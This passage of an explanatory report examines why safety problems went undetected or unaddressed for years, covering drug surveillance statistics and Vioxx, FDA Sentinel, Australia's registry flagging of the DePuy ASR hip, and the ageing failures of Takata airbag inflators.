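| 24,800 | 36 | 54 | 3.90 |

At the second look, the result would cross the threshold for a one-off test but not the sequential test's threshold, which is stricter because the team has looked before. The team therefore waits for another 11,000 patient-years of data. A much more dangerous drug would cross the sequential threshold at the first look.

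Lieu, Kulldorff and colleagues applied the approach to vaccines in *Real-Time Vaccine Safety Surveillance for the Early Detection of Adverse Events*. The rarest harms from vaccines are almost impossible to find in trials before licensing.

### How soon health-plan data would have flagged Vioxx

*Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks* (2007) ran the maximised test on old insurance claims from nine US health plans, as if the claims were arriving in real time. The study used five pairs of a drug and a harm already known to be linked, with Vioxx among the drugs, and two pairs with no known link. The test signalled four of the five known harms, between 13 and 39 months after surveillance began, and gave no signal for the two pairs with no known link.

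If that range applies to Vioxx, surveillance starting at its launch in May 1999 would have produced a signal between June 2000 and August 2002, 25 to 51 months before the withdrawal. Most of the dates from re-analyses of Merck's trials fall in the same period. But the researchers knew in advance which harms to test, and two harmless pairs are too few to show how often the method raises false alarms.

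A larger network would have detected the link sooner, since ten times as many members accumulate the same patient-years in about a tenth of the time. The method of comparison also affects detection time. Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite a Danish study that found the link after 1.5 years by comparing patients' prescriptions with their own earlier ones, adjusted for the general trend in prescribing, but only after 3.5 years by comparing groups of patients.

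### What more data cannot fix

Confounding is a difference between users and non-users, other than the drug, that affects the harm. With a large enough database, even a small bias from confounding becomes statistically significant. For example, doctors may have preferred Vioxx for older, frailer patients because it was easier on the stomach. If such patients had 20% more heart attacks for other reasons, a comparison with 298,000 patient-years per group would have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant excess of heart attacks even if the drug were harmless. On average, Americans used that much Vioxx in a little over two months.

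This may have happened when *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* searched European health records covering 30 million people. The relative risk was already 4.5 in the third quarter of 2000, then fell over the next two years and settled near 2. The method did not correct for confounding, and the paper acknowledges the increase might reflect bias. It also estimates that getting access to fresh records would have delayed detection by six months to a year.

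Miscoded outcomes usually make harm harder to detect. Insurers record diagnoses to pay bills, and Suling and Pigeot (2012), in *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*, warn that in most such databases nobody has checked the codes against medical charts. Suppose a third of the recorded heart attacks in the comparison group are errors, and users have the same number of errors per patient-year. A true relative risk of 1.4 then appears as 1.27, and the use needed to detect it rises from 81,000 to 115,000 patient-years per group.

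Changes in recording can even reverse a result. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes how a US team tested its sequential method on an older whooping-cough vaccine that trials had linked to more seizures than its replacement. The recorded seizure rate had been rising, most likely because the health plans were collecting data more thoroughly, and this made the newer vaccine look less safe than the older one.

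Sequential testing also controls false alarms for only one drug and one harm at a time. Suling and Pigeot point out that a database with 15,000 drugs and 15,000 kinds of reaction has 225 million possible drug-reaction pairs. If all the drugs were harmless and every pair had enough data, a 5% test would flag about 11 million pairs, half as harmful and half as protective. A team could divide the 5% by the number of pairs, but detecting a 40% increase would then take about 530,000 patient-years per group instead of 81,000.

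### How well Sentinel performs

The FDA launched its Sentinel System in 2016, after a pilot that began in 2009, to study drug safety using insurance claims and other health records. Its database covered 178 million health-plan members that year, so a shortage of patients is unlikely to be the main problem in studying widely used drugs.

Sentinel has mostly tested suspicions that arose elsewhere. *Real World Evidence for Post-Marketing Drug Safety Outcomes* (Lyons, 2026) describes one project that tested whether GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity, raise the risk of intentional self-harm. Between 2016 and 2024 the FDA judged Sentinel's standard analysis tools insufficient for 333 of 579 safety concerns, mainly because of the limits of claims data.

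In recent talks with drug companies about funding, FDA staff counted 784 analyses completed since 2016. These contributed to 12 labelling changes, four safety warnings and one product withdrawal, among other uses. Analyses that lead to no action can still be valuable, because finding no excess harm can keep a useful drug available to patients.

The record is weaker for harms that nobody suspected. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* (Norén, Donegan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the FDA recently searched Sentinel for unexpected harms from three drugs, including semaglutide, and found no new ones. The drugs may have had no undiscovered harms large enough to detect, or the method may have missed them. In a British pilot, reviewers examined about 500 statistical signals from general practitioners' records, dismissed more than 400 at the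 first check and found no new adverse reactions. Of more than 2,400 drug-safety signals from 1986 to 2019, only 2.9% came from epidemiological data, and most of those began as suspicions from other sources. Several of the paper's contributors work for drug regulators, including the FDA, so this is partly the regulators' own assessment.

A 2007 US law required the FDA to build an active surveillance system, now called Sentinel, and expanded the agency's safety powers, including its power to require further studies. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (2026) found no overall difference in the time to a drug's first safety action before and after the law. Among drugs with an action within five years of approval, the median time was shorter afterwards, but that comparison excludes drugs whose problems took longer to emerge. Because the law made several changes at once, the result is only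 indirect evidence about Sentinel.

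## Why did joint registries catch failing metal-on-metal hips earlier?

Insurance claims rarely show which model of implant a patient received. A joint registry records the model at every operation, along with any later operation on the same joint, so its staff can compare failure rates between models. Australia's registry flagged the ASR, a metal-on-metal hip, this way in September 2007, about four years after surgeons there began implanting it. The ASR stayed on sale for another 27 months in Australia and for up to 35 months elsewhere.

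### How the implant failed

DePuy Orthopaedics, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, sold the ASR (Articular Surface Replacement) hip implant in two versions. One was for total hip replacement, in which the surgeon replaces the top of the thigh bone with a metal ball on a stem. The other was for resurfacing, in which the surgeon keeps the bone and caps it with metal. Both versions used the same cup and had moving surfaces made of a cobalt-chromium alloy.

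All such joints shed some metal, but the ASR could wear unusually fast. Graves's *What is happening with hip replacement?* (2011), written when he directed the registry, explains that metal particles and ions collect around the joint and cause inflammation, which can badly damage bone and soft tissue. The patient then usually needs a revision, a second operation to replace some or all of the implant, and the result is often disappointing. The Parliament of Australia's *High revision rates*, a chapter from a Senate committee's inquiry, describes a man whose replacement for an ASR snapped within a year, after dead bone inside his thigh had kept it from bonding.

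Australia did not require clinical evidence specific to each new hip, so ordinary patients were the first large test of the ASR there.

### How a registry turns operations into a signal

The Australian registry began collecting data in September 1999 and covered the whole country by January 2003 (Zhou, Wall and colleagues, 2025, *Data Resource Profile*). Hospital staff fill in a form at each operation with details of the patient, the procedure and the implant. The registry checks these forms against hospital and state records and captures over 99% of joint replacements. It links each revision to the original operation and matches its records to the national death index so that it does not count a dead patient's hip as still in use.

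Patients have their operations at different times, so a simple percentage understates the failure rate. Suppose surgeons implant 1,000 hips and revise 20 in the first year. Of the other 980, only 600 have been in place long enough to provide a second year of data, and surgeons revise 12 of those. Dividing 32 revisions by 1,000 hips gives 3.2%. The registry uses the Kaplan–Meier method, which multiplies the proportions that survive each period. In this example 98% survive each year, and 0.98 × 0.98 is about 0.96, so the cumulative revision rate is about 4%. Plotting that rate against years since surgery gives a cumulative revision curve for each implant.

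In 2007 the registry called a resurfacing implant an outlier if its revision rate was more than twice that of all other resurfacing implants combined and the difference was statistically significant. Testing only for significance would flag popular implants for trivial differences, and testing only for a doubled rate would flag a new implant after one or two unlucky revisions. Independent surgeons also reviewed each finding before the registry named an implant.

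*Five-year results of the ASR XL Acetabular System* (2011) compares the two ASR versions with their alternatives, using data from Australian operations up to the end of 2009.

| Type of operation | ASR revised within five years (95% interval) | All other implants of that type (95% interval) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total hip | 9.3% (7.3 to 11.9) | 3.4% (3.3 to 3.5) | 2.7 |
| Resurfacing | 10.9% (8.7 to 13.6) | 4.0% (3.7 to 4.5) | 2.7 |

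By a rough calculation from the published intervals, both ratios are between 2.1 and 3.5. Of 1,000 patients with an ASR total hip, 93 would need a revision within five years, compared with 34 of 1,000 patients with other total hips. The implant therefore accounts for 59 of the 93 revisions, or 63%. The ASR total hip also did significantly worse than other metal-on-metal total hips, so the choice of metal does not fully explain its failures.

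A surgeon who had implanted 30 ASR resurfacings would expect about three revisions in five years instead of one, and could easily blame the extra two on bad luck. But by the sample-size formula, the registry needed only about 1,100 years of use per group to detect the difference between the resurfacing rates above, while a Vioxx safety team needed 81,000 to detect a 40% increase in heart attacks.

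Australian surgeons had implanted 1,167 ASR resurfacings by the end of 2009. If the pace was even from mid-2003, their patients reached a combined 1,100 years of use around the end of 2006. With a very large comparison group, about 400 years would have been enough, and they would have reached that in 2005. The registry might therefore have flagged the resurfacing a year or two sooner, but probably not much earlier.

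### From the first concern to the recall

The health department's chronology, published by the Parliament of Australia, supplies most of these dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2003 and 2004 | Australian surgeons first implant the resurfacing, then the total hip |
| October 2006 | The registry reports a higher revision rate for the resurfacing, but the difference is not significant |
| September 2007 | The registry tells the regulator that the resurfacing is an outlier, and publishes the finding in October |
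| September 2008 | The registry tells the regulator that the total hip is also an outlier; its October report limits this to hips with one type of stem |
| October 2009 | The registry reports a high revision rate for the total hip with any stem |
| December 2009 | DePuy withdraws both versions in Australia |
| April 2010 | The registry for England and Wales flags the ASR resurfacing cup |
| August 2010 | DePuy recalls both versions worldwide |

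September 2007 serves as the date when there was enough evidence against the resurfacing device. No one had to reconstruct that date afterwards because the registry ran the test at the time. There was enough evidence against the total hip a year later, 15 months before it was withdrawn in Australia.

DePuy attributed the worldwide recall to new data from England and Wales, where surgeons had revised about 12% of ASR resurfacings and 13% of ASR total hips within five years. Begun, Kulinskaya and MacGregor (2019), in *Risk-adjusted CUSUM control charts for shared frailty survival models*, tested whether better statistics would have produced a signal there sooner. CUSUM is short for cumulative sum, a form of sequential testing. In its basic form, an analyst calculates a score for each quarter:

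score = O × ln(HR) − (HR − 1) × E

O is the number of revisions and E is the number expected if the implant performed normally. HR is the increase in risk the analyst wants to detect. If HR is 1.5, a quarter with six revisions where three were expected scores 0.93. The analyst adds each score to a running total and resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative, so early good results cannot hide a later deterioration. A total above a preset limit triggers an alarm.

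A version of this test, with limits meant to keep the chance of a false alarm to about 10%, flagged the ASR cup in the third or fourth quarter of 2009. That was only about half a year before the registry's own alarm, and two years after Australia's. Incomplete data may explain more of the gap, since Begun and colleagues suspect the registry missed some revisions in its early years.

The same test flagged another metal cup, Biomet's M2A-38, three to four years before the registry did in 2014. But most versions of the test flagged it only in the first half of 2011, and surgeons implanted the last cup that June. The earlier warning would have spared few patients the implant, though doctors could have sooner started checking patients who already had it.

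### Were surgeons positioning the cup badly?

Johnson & Johnson met the Australian regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), in September 2007 to discuss the resurfacing device's revision rate. The company proposed more training for surgeons, agreed to supply only those who took it, and promised to send a safety notice to surgeons who used the implant. Hammett, a TGA official, later told the Senate inquiry that the regulator's expert group had advised in 2007 that the revisions might be due to the difficulty of implanting the device. But the group first discussed the ASR in May 2008, when it endorsed measures that the company had proposed eight months earlier. In Britain, official notices about the ASR before the recall gave only advice on positioning it.

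Poor positioning could plausibly explain the ASR's failures, because if the cup sits at too steep an angle, the ball presses on its rim and the metal wears faster. But the registry had compared the ASR with other resurfacings, which are difficult operations too. If the ASR was harder to position than its rivals, that was a fault in the product.

Evidence from England and Wales also counts against blaming surgeons. Begun and colleagues excluded revisions in the first three months, because surgical technique might have directly caused those failures, and the ASR cup still triggered the alarm. Allowing for differences between hospitals delayed the alarm by at most one quarter. Neither adjustment settles the question, because a badly angled cup can take years to wear out and surgeons in the same hospital differ in skill.

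The failure of the total hip is stronger evidence. The total hip involved a different operation on the thigh bone from the resurfacing, but it used the same cup and had a similar excess of revisions. Graves told the inquiry that nobody had immediately connected the two problems. The company's training requirement applied to the resurfacing, although almost four-fifths of Australian ASR patients had the total hip.

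Evaluating the training also took time. The TGA said that it monitored the ASR for "a reasonable period" to see whether training helped, but by 2009, hips implanted in 2008 could show little about five-year failure. There were also fewer new operations to judge by, because 15 surgeons had abandoned the resurfacing over the training requirement by May 2008, while 16 had said they would continue.

### Why sales continued after the finding

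The registry could identify a failing implant but had no power to take it off the market. It gave its findings to the TGA, which asked the company for an explanation and then consulted its expert group before deciding what to do.

The registry sent the TGA its 2007 data in September 2007, and again in February 2008 when the TGA asked for a second copy. The expert group reviewed the data in May and June 2008 and then did not meet for 18 months. From September 2008 to July 2009, the TGA suspended its process while it reviewed whether it was treating manufacturers fairly. It concluded that it was and resumed the process. By December 2009, about 30 flagged implants were waiting for review, partly because manufacturers had been slow to reply. Some members of the expert group complained that the TGA's earlier actions had been "too weak and too slow".

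The TGA had reasons for not withdrawing every outlier automatically. Hammett told the inquiry that the registry had identified 76 devices with high revision rates and that only 15 had left the market after review. He said many of the others were useful to patients. A high rate can result from one poor combination of parts or from the kind of patients who receive the implant. But the low number of withdrawals could equally mean that the regulator was too lenient.

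In October 2009 the TGA told Johnson & Johnson that it would have to justify keeping the ASR on sale. The company replied that falling sales had made the product unviable, and DePuy withdrew it two months later. If the TGA recognised the fault only in October 2009, the action lag was two months and most of the delay was detection lag. If the outlier finding of 2007 counts as recognition, the action lag was 27 months. The second reading seems fairer for the resurfacing device, since both the company and the regulator had accepted by 2007 that its revision rate was too high.

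Some patients received the ASR after the registry first flagged it. One woman had a resurfacing in November 2008, 14 months after that finding. A television programme later prompted her to ask for a blood test, which showed very high levels of cobalt and chromium. A surgeon removed the implant in November 2010.

If Australian surgeons implanted the total hip at an even pace from 2004 to 2009, they implanted about 1,650 of the 4,406 after September 2007. At 59 extra revisions per 1,000 hips, about 100 of those patients needed a revision within five years that they would have avoided with another implant. The same assumptions for the 93,000 ASR patients worldwide give about 38,000 implants after the finding and about 2,200 extra revisions. These figures are rough because sales rose after the launch and fell sharply towards the end.

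In October 2007, almost three years before the worldwide recall, the TGA told foreign regulators about the restrictions on the resurfacing device.

### What the Senate inquiry concluded

The inquiry took up the ASR after a television investigation in May 2011. The committee acknowledged that Australia was the first country to remove the implant, but found that the response should have been faster and patients had received too little information. It was "deeply disturbed" by Johnson & Johnson's apparent slowness to act. When asked when it first knew of the high revision rate, the company cited the registry's 2006 report, which had found no significant difference, and the British data of 2010. The committee thought it highly unlikely that the company had learned of the problem only in 2010, since the company had met with the TGA in 2007 and the implant had been withdrawn in Australia in 2009.

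Johnson & Johnson's own incident reports would have been a poor substitute for the registry. The company sent the TGA 401 reports of adverse events with the ASR, but only 69 arrived before December 2009. The other 83% came after the withdrawal had begun.

The committee made 18 recommendations, including more rigorous assessment of higher-risk devices before sale, according to Clinica's *Australian Senate committee voices shock at DePuy hip patient experiences*. It also saw merit in requiring at least two years of clinical evidence. That requirement would have helped only partly with the ASR, because its total hip had its clearest excess of revisions more than 18 months after surgery.

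### What a count of revisions misses

A registry that counts revisions does not count a painful hip as a failure until a surgeon operates on it. One man with an ASR total hip complained of thigh and groin pain for more than two years while his surgeon blamed his back, and the registry would have counted his hip as a success throughout. Publicity after a recall can instead make an implant's later figures look worse, because worried patients and surgeons may choose revision sooner.

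To capture more of these problems, the Australian registry began asking patients about their symptoms in a 2018 pilot and extended the survey nationally in 2020. Between 50% and 70% of patients in the pilot completed the questionnaires. The later questionnaire comes six months after surgery, which is too early to detect an implant that wears out in its third year.

The outlier rule also misses moderate harm. An implant with 1.8 times the usual revision rate stays below the twofold threshold however many patients receive it. The Senate committee thought that threshold looked somewhat arbitrary. For new implants, the problem is too little data. If surgeons use a model in 50 patients a year, it takes more than six years to accumulate 1,100 years of use, even if nobody dies or needs a revision.

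### The United States without a national registry

The FDA never approved the resurfacing implant for sale in the United States. It considered resurfacing a new procedure and required a clinical trial. DePuy submitted trial data in late 2007 and withdrew its application in 2009. The total hip did not need a trial, because the FDA cleared it as substantially equivalent to implants already on sale.

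The United States had no national registry of hip patients at the time, so the FDA had to rely on incident reports and on results from abroad. American surgeons could still buy the total hip for months after DePuy withdrew it in Australia.

State registries have since filled part of the gap. *Early Identification of Poorly Performing Implants in Michigan* describes the Vanguard XP, a knee implant that the FDA cleared in 2013 through the same equivalence route. Researchers had begun a trial in Denmark but never posted results on the public trial register. They published an article advising against the implant in 2020, seven years after the clearance.

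### Registry surveillance in 2025 and 2026

The Australian registry recorded its millionth hip procedure in September 2025, according to the Australian Orthopaedic Association's *AOANJRR milestone* (2025). Its outlier process now has three stages, as Zhou and colleagues describe:

1. Software flags an implant if its revision rate is more than twice the median for its class and chance is an unlikely explanation.
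2. The registry's clinicians and statisticians adjust for differences between patients and check whether the excess remains.
3. An independent panel of surgeons decides whether to name the implant in the annual report.

Regulators and manufacturers can see updated figures every day. But in 2025 hospitals were still posting paper forms to the registry once a month, so the newest operations may be missing from those figures for weeks.

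Public warnings are less common elsewhere. *Frequency of safety signals from scientific reports, manufactures, registers, and other sources* used the national registries of Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, Sweden and Switzerland, the five that publicly name outliers.

Implants can stay in use long after a registry flags them. *Safety notices and registry outlier data measure different aspects of safety* found 35 brands of knee implant that were still on the market after registries had named them as outliers. For some of them, its search tool found no safety notice. The Australian registry (AOANJRR)'s 2025 list, *Prostheses Investigations*, has a folder of 16 items headed "Re-identified and still used". Some of these findings may concern only one variant or combination of parts, so they do not prove that every such product should be withdrawn.

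Registries may prevent more harm by changing surgeons' choices than by prompting recalls. Okafor, Nghiem and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Are joint replacement registries cost-effective?* that the Australian registry had produced benefits worth about ten times its cost since 1999. Avoided revisions saved AU$280 million, while recalled implants accounted for only AU$24 million. The estimate depends on a statistical comparison with countries and periods without registries, and at least one contributor to the paper works with the registry. But the ASR fits this pattern, since many Australian surgeons had stopped using it before DePuy withdrew it.

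## Why did Takata's airbag inflators pass their tests and rupture years later?

Takata's airbag inflators passed their tests because the company fired them when they were new, or after artificial ageing that dried the propellant. In a car, the propellant slowly absorbed moisture, and the damage took six years or more to become dangerous. An inflator does nothing until a crash, so it can decay for ten years without the driver noticing.

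### How damp propellant bursts a steel case

An inflator is a steel canister with two solid propellants inside. An igniter lights the booster propellant, which lights the main propellant, a compound based on ammonium nitrate that Takata pressed into wafers or tablets. The main propellant should burn in layers from the outside in, producing gas that leaves through vents and fills the bag in less than a tenth of a second.

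Blomquist, in *Expert Report of Harold R. Blomquist, Ph.D*, reviewed the work of five groups of investigators for NHTSA and found that they broadly agreed on how this goes wrong:

1. Moist air seeps past the seals over several years.
2. The booster absorbs most of the moisture at first and so protects the main propellant. Once water makes up about 2% of the booster's weight, the main propellant takes it up faster.
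3. When the inflator gets hot, as in a car parked in the sun, the booster releases water and the main propellant absorbs some of it. The water moves back as the inflator cools.
4. With each cycle, small ammonium nitrate crystals merge into larger ones and leave pores between them.
5. In a crash, hot gas enters the pores and ignites the propellant throughout instead of layer by layer. The pressure, which normally peaks at around 40 megapascals, reaches 80 to 100 and bursts the case.

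The last step is so violent because pressure and burning reinforce each other. Orbital ATK's *Takata Inflator Rupture Root Cause Summary Report* (2016), which the rocket maker produced for ten carmakers, uses a standard formula for the burn rate, r = aP^n, where P is the pressure and a and n are constants of the propellant. The inflator makes gas at a rate proportional to the burning area A times r. Gas leaves through the vents at a rate roughly proportional to P. Setting the two rates equal gives the pressure at which they balance:

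P is proportional to A^(1/(1 − n))

Fresh propellant has an n of about 0.5 near its normal peak pressure, so the balancing pressure rises with the square of the burning area, and 41% more area doubles it. Orbital ATK found signs that n can rise to about 0.8 in porous propellant. At that value, the pressure rises with the fifth power of the area, and 15% more area doubles it. These figures are rough because an inflator burns too briefly for the pressure to settle, but in one laboratory firing that Blomquist describes, the burning area instantly jumped 4.75-fold.

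The propellant's chemistry hardly changed. In a technical report, Takata (2016) measured an average energy release of 4,321 joules per gram from new propellant and 4,322 from propellant in 20 inflators returned from cars. Pressure also gave poor early warning. As the propellant wafers swelled with age, the peak pressure in test firings fell slightly, then jumped once the damage passed a threshold. An engineer who test-fired some six-year-old inflators might well have concluded that they were becoming less forceful.

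### Why the tests missed it

Takata checked the seals of new inflators with helium, and every inflator that later ruptured from ageing had passed. The helium test finds leaks that gas can flow through when there is a pressure difference. Most of the moisture came in by diffusion, moving slowly from humid air outside to drier air inside. Takata acknowledges that the industry's standard test does not detect this. When investigators repeated the test on 50 inflators that had aged in cars, only three exceeded the leak limit for new ones.

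The seals in the passenger inflators also had a design weakness. Takata crimped the metal case over the same area where a rubber O-ring was supposed to seal it. Orbital ATK calculated that the O-ring might not be squeezed at all at a crimp diameter of 52.65 mm, the largest the drawings allowed. Many of the inflators it examined exceeded that diameter.

Carmakers also required tests that put inflators through heat, cold and humidity to imitate years on the road. Engineers often speed up ageing by raising the temperature, because most chemical decay goes faster when it is hot. But according to Blomquist, the hot phase of these tests dried the main propellant, and the cold phase drew in air that was too cold to hold much water. Takata and the German research institute Fraunhofer estimated that one run of a typical high-humidity test moved only about a fortieth as much moisture into the inflator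 as they found in inflators returned from cars. Running the test for longer at the same settings would have aged the inflator further without necessarily making it damper.

Orbital ATK refused to start its own ageing tests until it knew the cause of the ruptures. It feared that a test designed without that knowledge could reproduce a few known failures and still give wrong results for other inflators and climates.

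Takata calls the sensitivity to moisture "unanticipated" and blames standard industry-wide methods. That explains how the inflators could pass, but it is a weaker excuse for not devising a better test. Takata notes in its own report that ammonium nitrate readily absorbs water, and it later made versions with a desiccant (a drying agent) for protection. Takata also falsified some test data, although the first phase of an audit requested by Honda (2016) found that this had not hidden any additional risk of rupture in the inflators it covered.

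### How long an inflator lasts in each climate

Exponent, an engineering firm working for Honda, built a computer model that adds up the moisture moving in and out of the inflator over its life. When the total reaches 8% of the main propellant's weight, the model classifies the inflator as at risk. NHTSA used the results to divide the country into three zones.

| Zone | Modelled years until risk of rupture | Example cities |
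|---|---|---|
| A, hot and humid | 6 to 9 | Miami 8.3, Houston 9.0 |
| B, less hot and humid | 10 to 15 | Phoenix 11.8, Washington 12.6 |
| C, least hot and humid | 15 to 25 | Detroit 14.5, Denver 19.1 |

The model agrees well with experience in the most humid areas, where the inflator type used to check it first ruptured in year nine. That type had the highest rupture rate, so the model may be too pessimistic for others. The results are also sensitive to how much moisture the propellant contained when it left the factory. Takata originally allowed up to 0.12% by weight and later cut the limit to 0.05%. The times in the table assume the later limit. Under the earlier one, Miami's time falls from 8.3 years to 6.4.

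Climate made a large difference even within Florida. Takata fired inflators of one type, returned from a single car model, and Orbital ATK mapped the failures by county. These are the counties with the most tests, together with Duval in the north:

| County | Inflators fired | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broward (Fort Lauderdale) | 645 | 55 | 8.5% |
| Miami-Dade | 544 | 45 | 8.3% |
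| Orange (Orlando) | 379 | 11 | 2.9% |
| Palm Beach | 362 | 25 | 6.9% |
| Hillsborough (Tampa) | 326 | 9 | 2.8% |
| Duval (Jacksonville) | 192 | 3 | 1.6% |

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap between Broward and Duval. The 95% intervals are roughly 6% to 11% and 0.3% to 4.5%.

The failure rate also depended on the car model. One variant of this inflator failed in 188 of 6,452 firings (2.9%) when taken from one model and in none of 9,264 when taken from another. The inflators' age may explain part of the difference, but Takata also found that inflators reach higher peak temperatures in some cars than in others under the same sun.

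Those rates are for a particularly bad design. Across all the returned types, 660 of about 245,000 inflators ruptured when fired, or 0.27%. The rate was 0.58% for cars serviced in the most humid group of states and zero for those in the driest.

### Why the early years look clean

Suppose a carmaker sells 100,000 cars in a humid zone, each with one susceptible inflator. The number of ruptures it should expect depends on how often the airbags fire. The table assumes that one car in 200 has a crash each year that fires its airbag, or 500 cars a year, and all its figures would change in proportion to that rate. It also assumes that no inflator ruptures in its first nine years, the upper end of the modelled range for Zone A, and that after this a fixed share of deployments ends in a rupture. For that share, the table uses 0.58%, Takata's average for the most humid states, and 8.5%, the rate for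 the bad design in Broward County.

| Years since sale | Airbags fired so far | Expected ruptures at 0.58% | Expected ruptures at 8.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,500 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 4,500 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 3 | 43 |
| 12 | 6,000 | 9 | 128 |
| 15 | 7,500 | 17 | 255 |

In reality the risk would climb gradually, and owners would scrap some of the cars before year 15. But the clean record in the first nine years does not depend on the deployment rate.

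That record would look like strong evidence of safety. After 4,500 deployments without a rupture, a statistician could say with 95% confidence that the rupture rate was below about one in 1,500. This would be correct for inflators up to nine years old, but the average rate in the following years would be almost nine times as high. Selling ten times as many cars would produce a tighter limit and an even more misleading forecast. For Vioxx, more patient-years would have exposed the harm sooner, but for an ageing fault, use only counts if the product is old enough. (A learned system that passed its tests can also get worse through drift, though for other reasons.)

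Sales growth can then hide the first failures. If the carmaker sells another 100,000 cars each year, ten batches are on the road in the tenth year and about 5,000 airbags fire. Only 500 of those are in the oldest batch, where three rupture. Dividing all ruptures by all deployments gives 0.06%, a tenth of the true rate for old inflators. Calculating the rate separately for cars of each age avoids this error.

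Someone investigating individual ruptures needs far less data, because a sound inflator does not shoot steel fragments at the driver. Takata and Honda knew of ruptures from 2004, but the hard part was working out which other inflators had the same fault.

### One factory explanation after another

Borris (2015), then NHTSA's acting head of enforcement, gave the agency's account of the recalls in *Supplemental Statement for the Record*. The first US rupture in his chronology occurred in a 2002 Honda Accord in Alabama in May 2004. Honda and Takata told NHTSA it was an anomaly. Another rupture followed in Arizona in February 2007, then three more by the end of 2008.

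| Date | Action | Explanation at the time |
|---|---|---|
| November 2008 | Honda recalls 3,940 cars | Workers mishandled propellant during six weeks in autumn 2000 |
| June and July 2009 | Honda expands the recall twice | Mishandling, though two ruptures had occurred outside the first recall |
| February 2010 | Honda adds all inflators that might contain wafers from one press | The press made wafers that burned too fast |
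| April and December 2011 | Honda adds cars that may have received faulty spare parts, then more cars after another rupture | Faulty inflators had reached cars outside the recall |
| April 2013 | Takata reports a defect in passenger inflators, and five carmakers recall them | A machine failed to reject bad wafers, and propellant got damp at a plant in Mexico |
| June to November 2014 | Carmakers collect inflators from hot, humid regions, then begin regional recalls | Long exposure to heat and humidity |
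| 18 May 2015 | Takata admits a defect nationwide | Several causes, including slow damage from heat and humidity |

Each factory explanation implied that inflators made outside the stated dates or on other machines would not rupture, which anyone could check. The first prediction failed within six months, when in April 2009 an airbag ruptured in Florida in a car outside the recall. A month later another rupture killed a driver in Oklahoma. That November, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Honda's recalls were wide enough. It accepted the new explanation about the press and closed the inquiry after Honda expanded the recall in February 2010. By the end of 2011 Honda had recalled more than a million cars by Borris's count, though NHTSA's *Fact Sheet* puts the eventual total for these recalls at 2.5 million.

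The explanations were persuasive because they were partly true. Takata had made some propellant badly, and investigators later confirmed that low-density wafers caused many of the early ruptures. A recall based on a real fault looks successful for a while, and when another inflator ruptures, it is easy to conclude that the recall just covered slightly too few cars.

By April 2013, the locations of the ruptures suggested that a factory fault was not the only cause, because a factory fault alone should have appeared wherever the cars were sold. Six passenger inflators had ruptured in US cars: four in Puerto Rico, one in Florida, and one elsewhere in a car that had been in Florida for most of its life. Puerto Rico and Florida have less than a tenth of the US population. If each rupture had a one-in-ten chance of involving a car from there, the chance that all six would is about one in a million.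 This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because an analyst would have noticed the pattern before choosing the test.

In its report that month, Takata said that heat and humidity made the factory faults worse. Takata could therefore explain the locations without conceding that well-made inflators could fail. Stronger evidence came between August 2013 and April 2014, when NHTSA received three complaints of ruptures in cars not covered by any passenger-inflator recall. Takata confirmed the three ruptures in May 2014 and reported three more. All six cars had spent their service lives in Florida or Puerto Rico.

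Even a rupture outside the 2013 recall did not conclusively disprove the factory theory. In June 2014, Takata found that the production records behind that recall might be incomplete, according to a hearing document from the U.S. House of Representatives (2015), so the recall could have missed inflators it was meant to cover. Better records would have allowed investigators to reject the theory sooner.

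Over the following months, NHTSA urged Takata to declare the driver inflators defective nationwide, but the company refused until May 2015. The U.S. Department of Transportation said then that the recalls would cover nearly 34 million vehicles, while NHTSA later put the figure at about 22 million inflators.

The passenger recalls of May 2015 still stopped at the 2008 model year, partly because no inflator in a newer car had ruptured. But those cars were at most about eight years old, so the lack of ruptures was weak evidence that their inflators would last. In May 2016 NHTSA extended the recalls to all remaining front inflators without a drying agent, an estimated 38 million more. Carmakers were to recall them in stages by age and climate, each stage before the date when the model predicted that its inflators would become dangerous.

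### Was the lag really eleven years?

Accounts of the scandal often measure the delay from a failure with one cause to the recognition of a different cause. They give it as eleven years, from the Alabama rupture in May 2004 to the national admission in May 2015, or twelve if counted from a rupture in Switzerland in 2003.

Blomquist divides the inflators into those Takata made badly and those it made as designed but which could not withstand years of heat and humidity. The youngest inflator to rupture in the second group was about 7.5 years old. Production began around June 2000, so ageing could not explain the Alabama rupture in 2004 or, if 7.5 years is roughly the minimum age for such a rupture, the Arizona rupture in early 2007.

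| Fault | From | To | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both faults treated as one | Alabama rupture, May 2004 | National admission, May 2015 | 132 months |
| Bad manufacture | Alabama rupture, May 2004 | First recall, November 2008 | 54 months |
| Bad manufacture, leaving out Alabama | Arizona rupture, February 2007 | First recall, November 2008 | 21 months |
| Ageing | Passenger rupture in Puerto Rico, reported November 2011 | National admission, May 2015 | 42 months |
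| Ageing, counting only ruptures outside the recalls | First complaint, August 2013 | National admission, May 2015 | 21 months |

The best estimate of the lag for ageing is probably 42 months, counted from the Puerto Rico rupture. The car was a 2001 Honda Civic, so its inflator was about ten years old, and it had been in a climate where ageing could make it fail. In 2013 Takata blamed ruptures like this one on bad manufacture, and if that was correct, the lag should be counted from a later date. If the lag was 42 months, more than eleven of the 15 years between the start of production and the national admission were latency, when no inflator was yet known to have ruptured from age.

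The two groups overlap somewhat. One of the ruptures in 2007 and 2008 happened in Puerto Rico, in a car whose inflator was about seven years old, and a badly made wafer in a humid place would also have aged. Honda acknowledged this overlap when it tested inflators from the early recalls that owners had never replaced, which had been exposed to both problems after 14 to 16 years in cars. Ageing may therefore have contributed to some early ruptures, which would lengthen the detection lag for ageing by up to about four years.

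### Deaths and unrepaired cars

NHTSA has confirmed 28 deaths in the United States from ruptures of these inflators and counts at least 400 alleged injuries. It had confirmed only seven deaths by October 2015, so three-quarters of the confirmations came after Takata admitted the defect nationwide, when defective inflators were still in cars.

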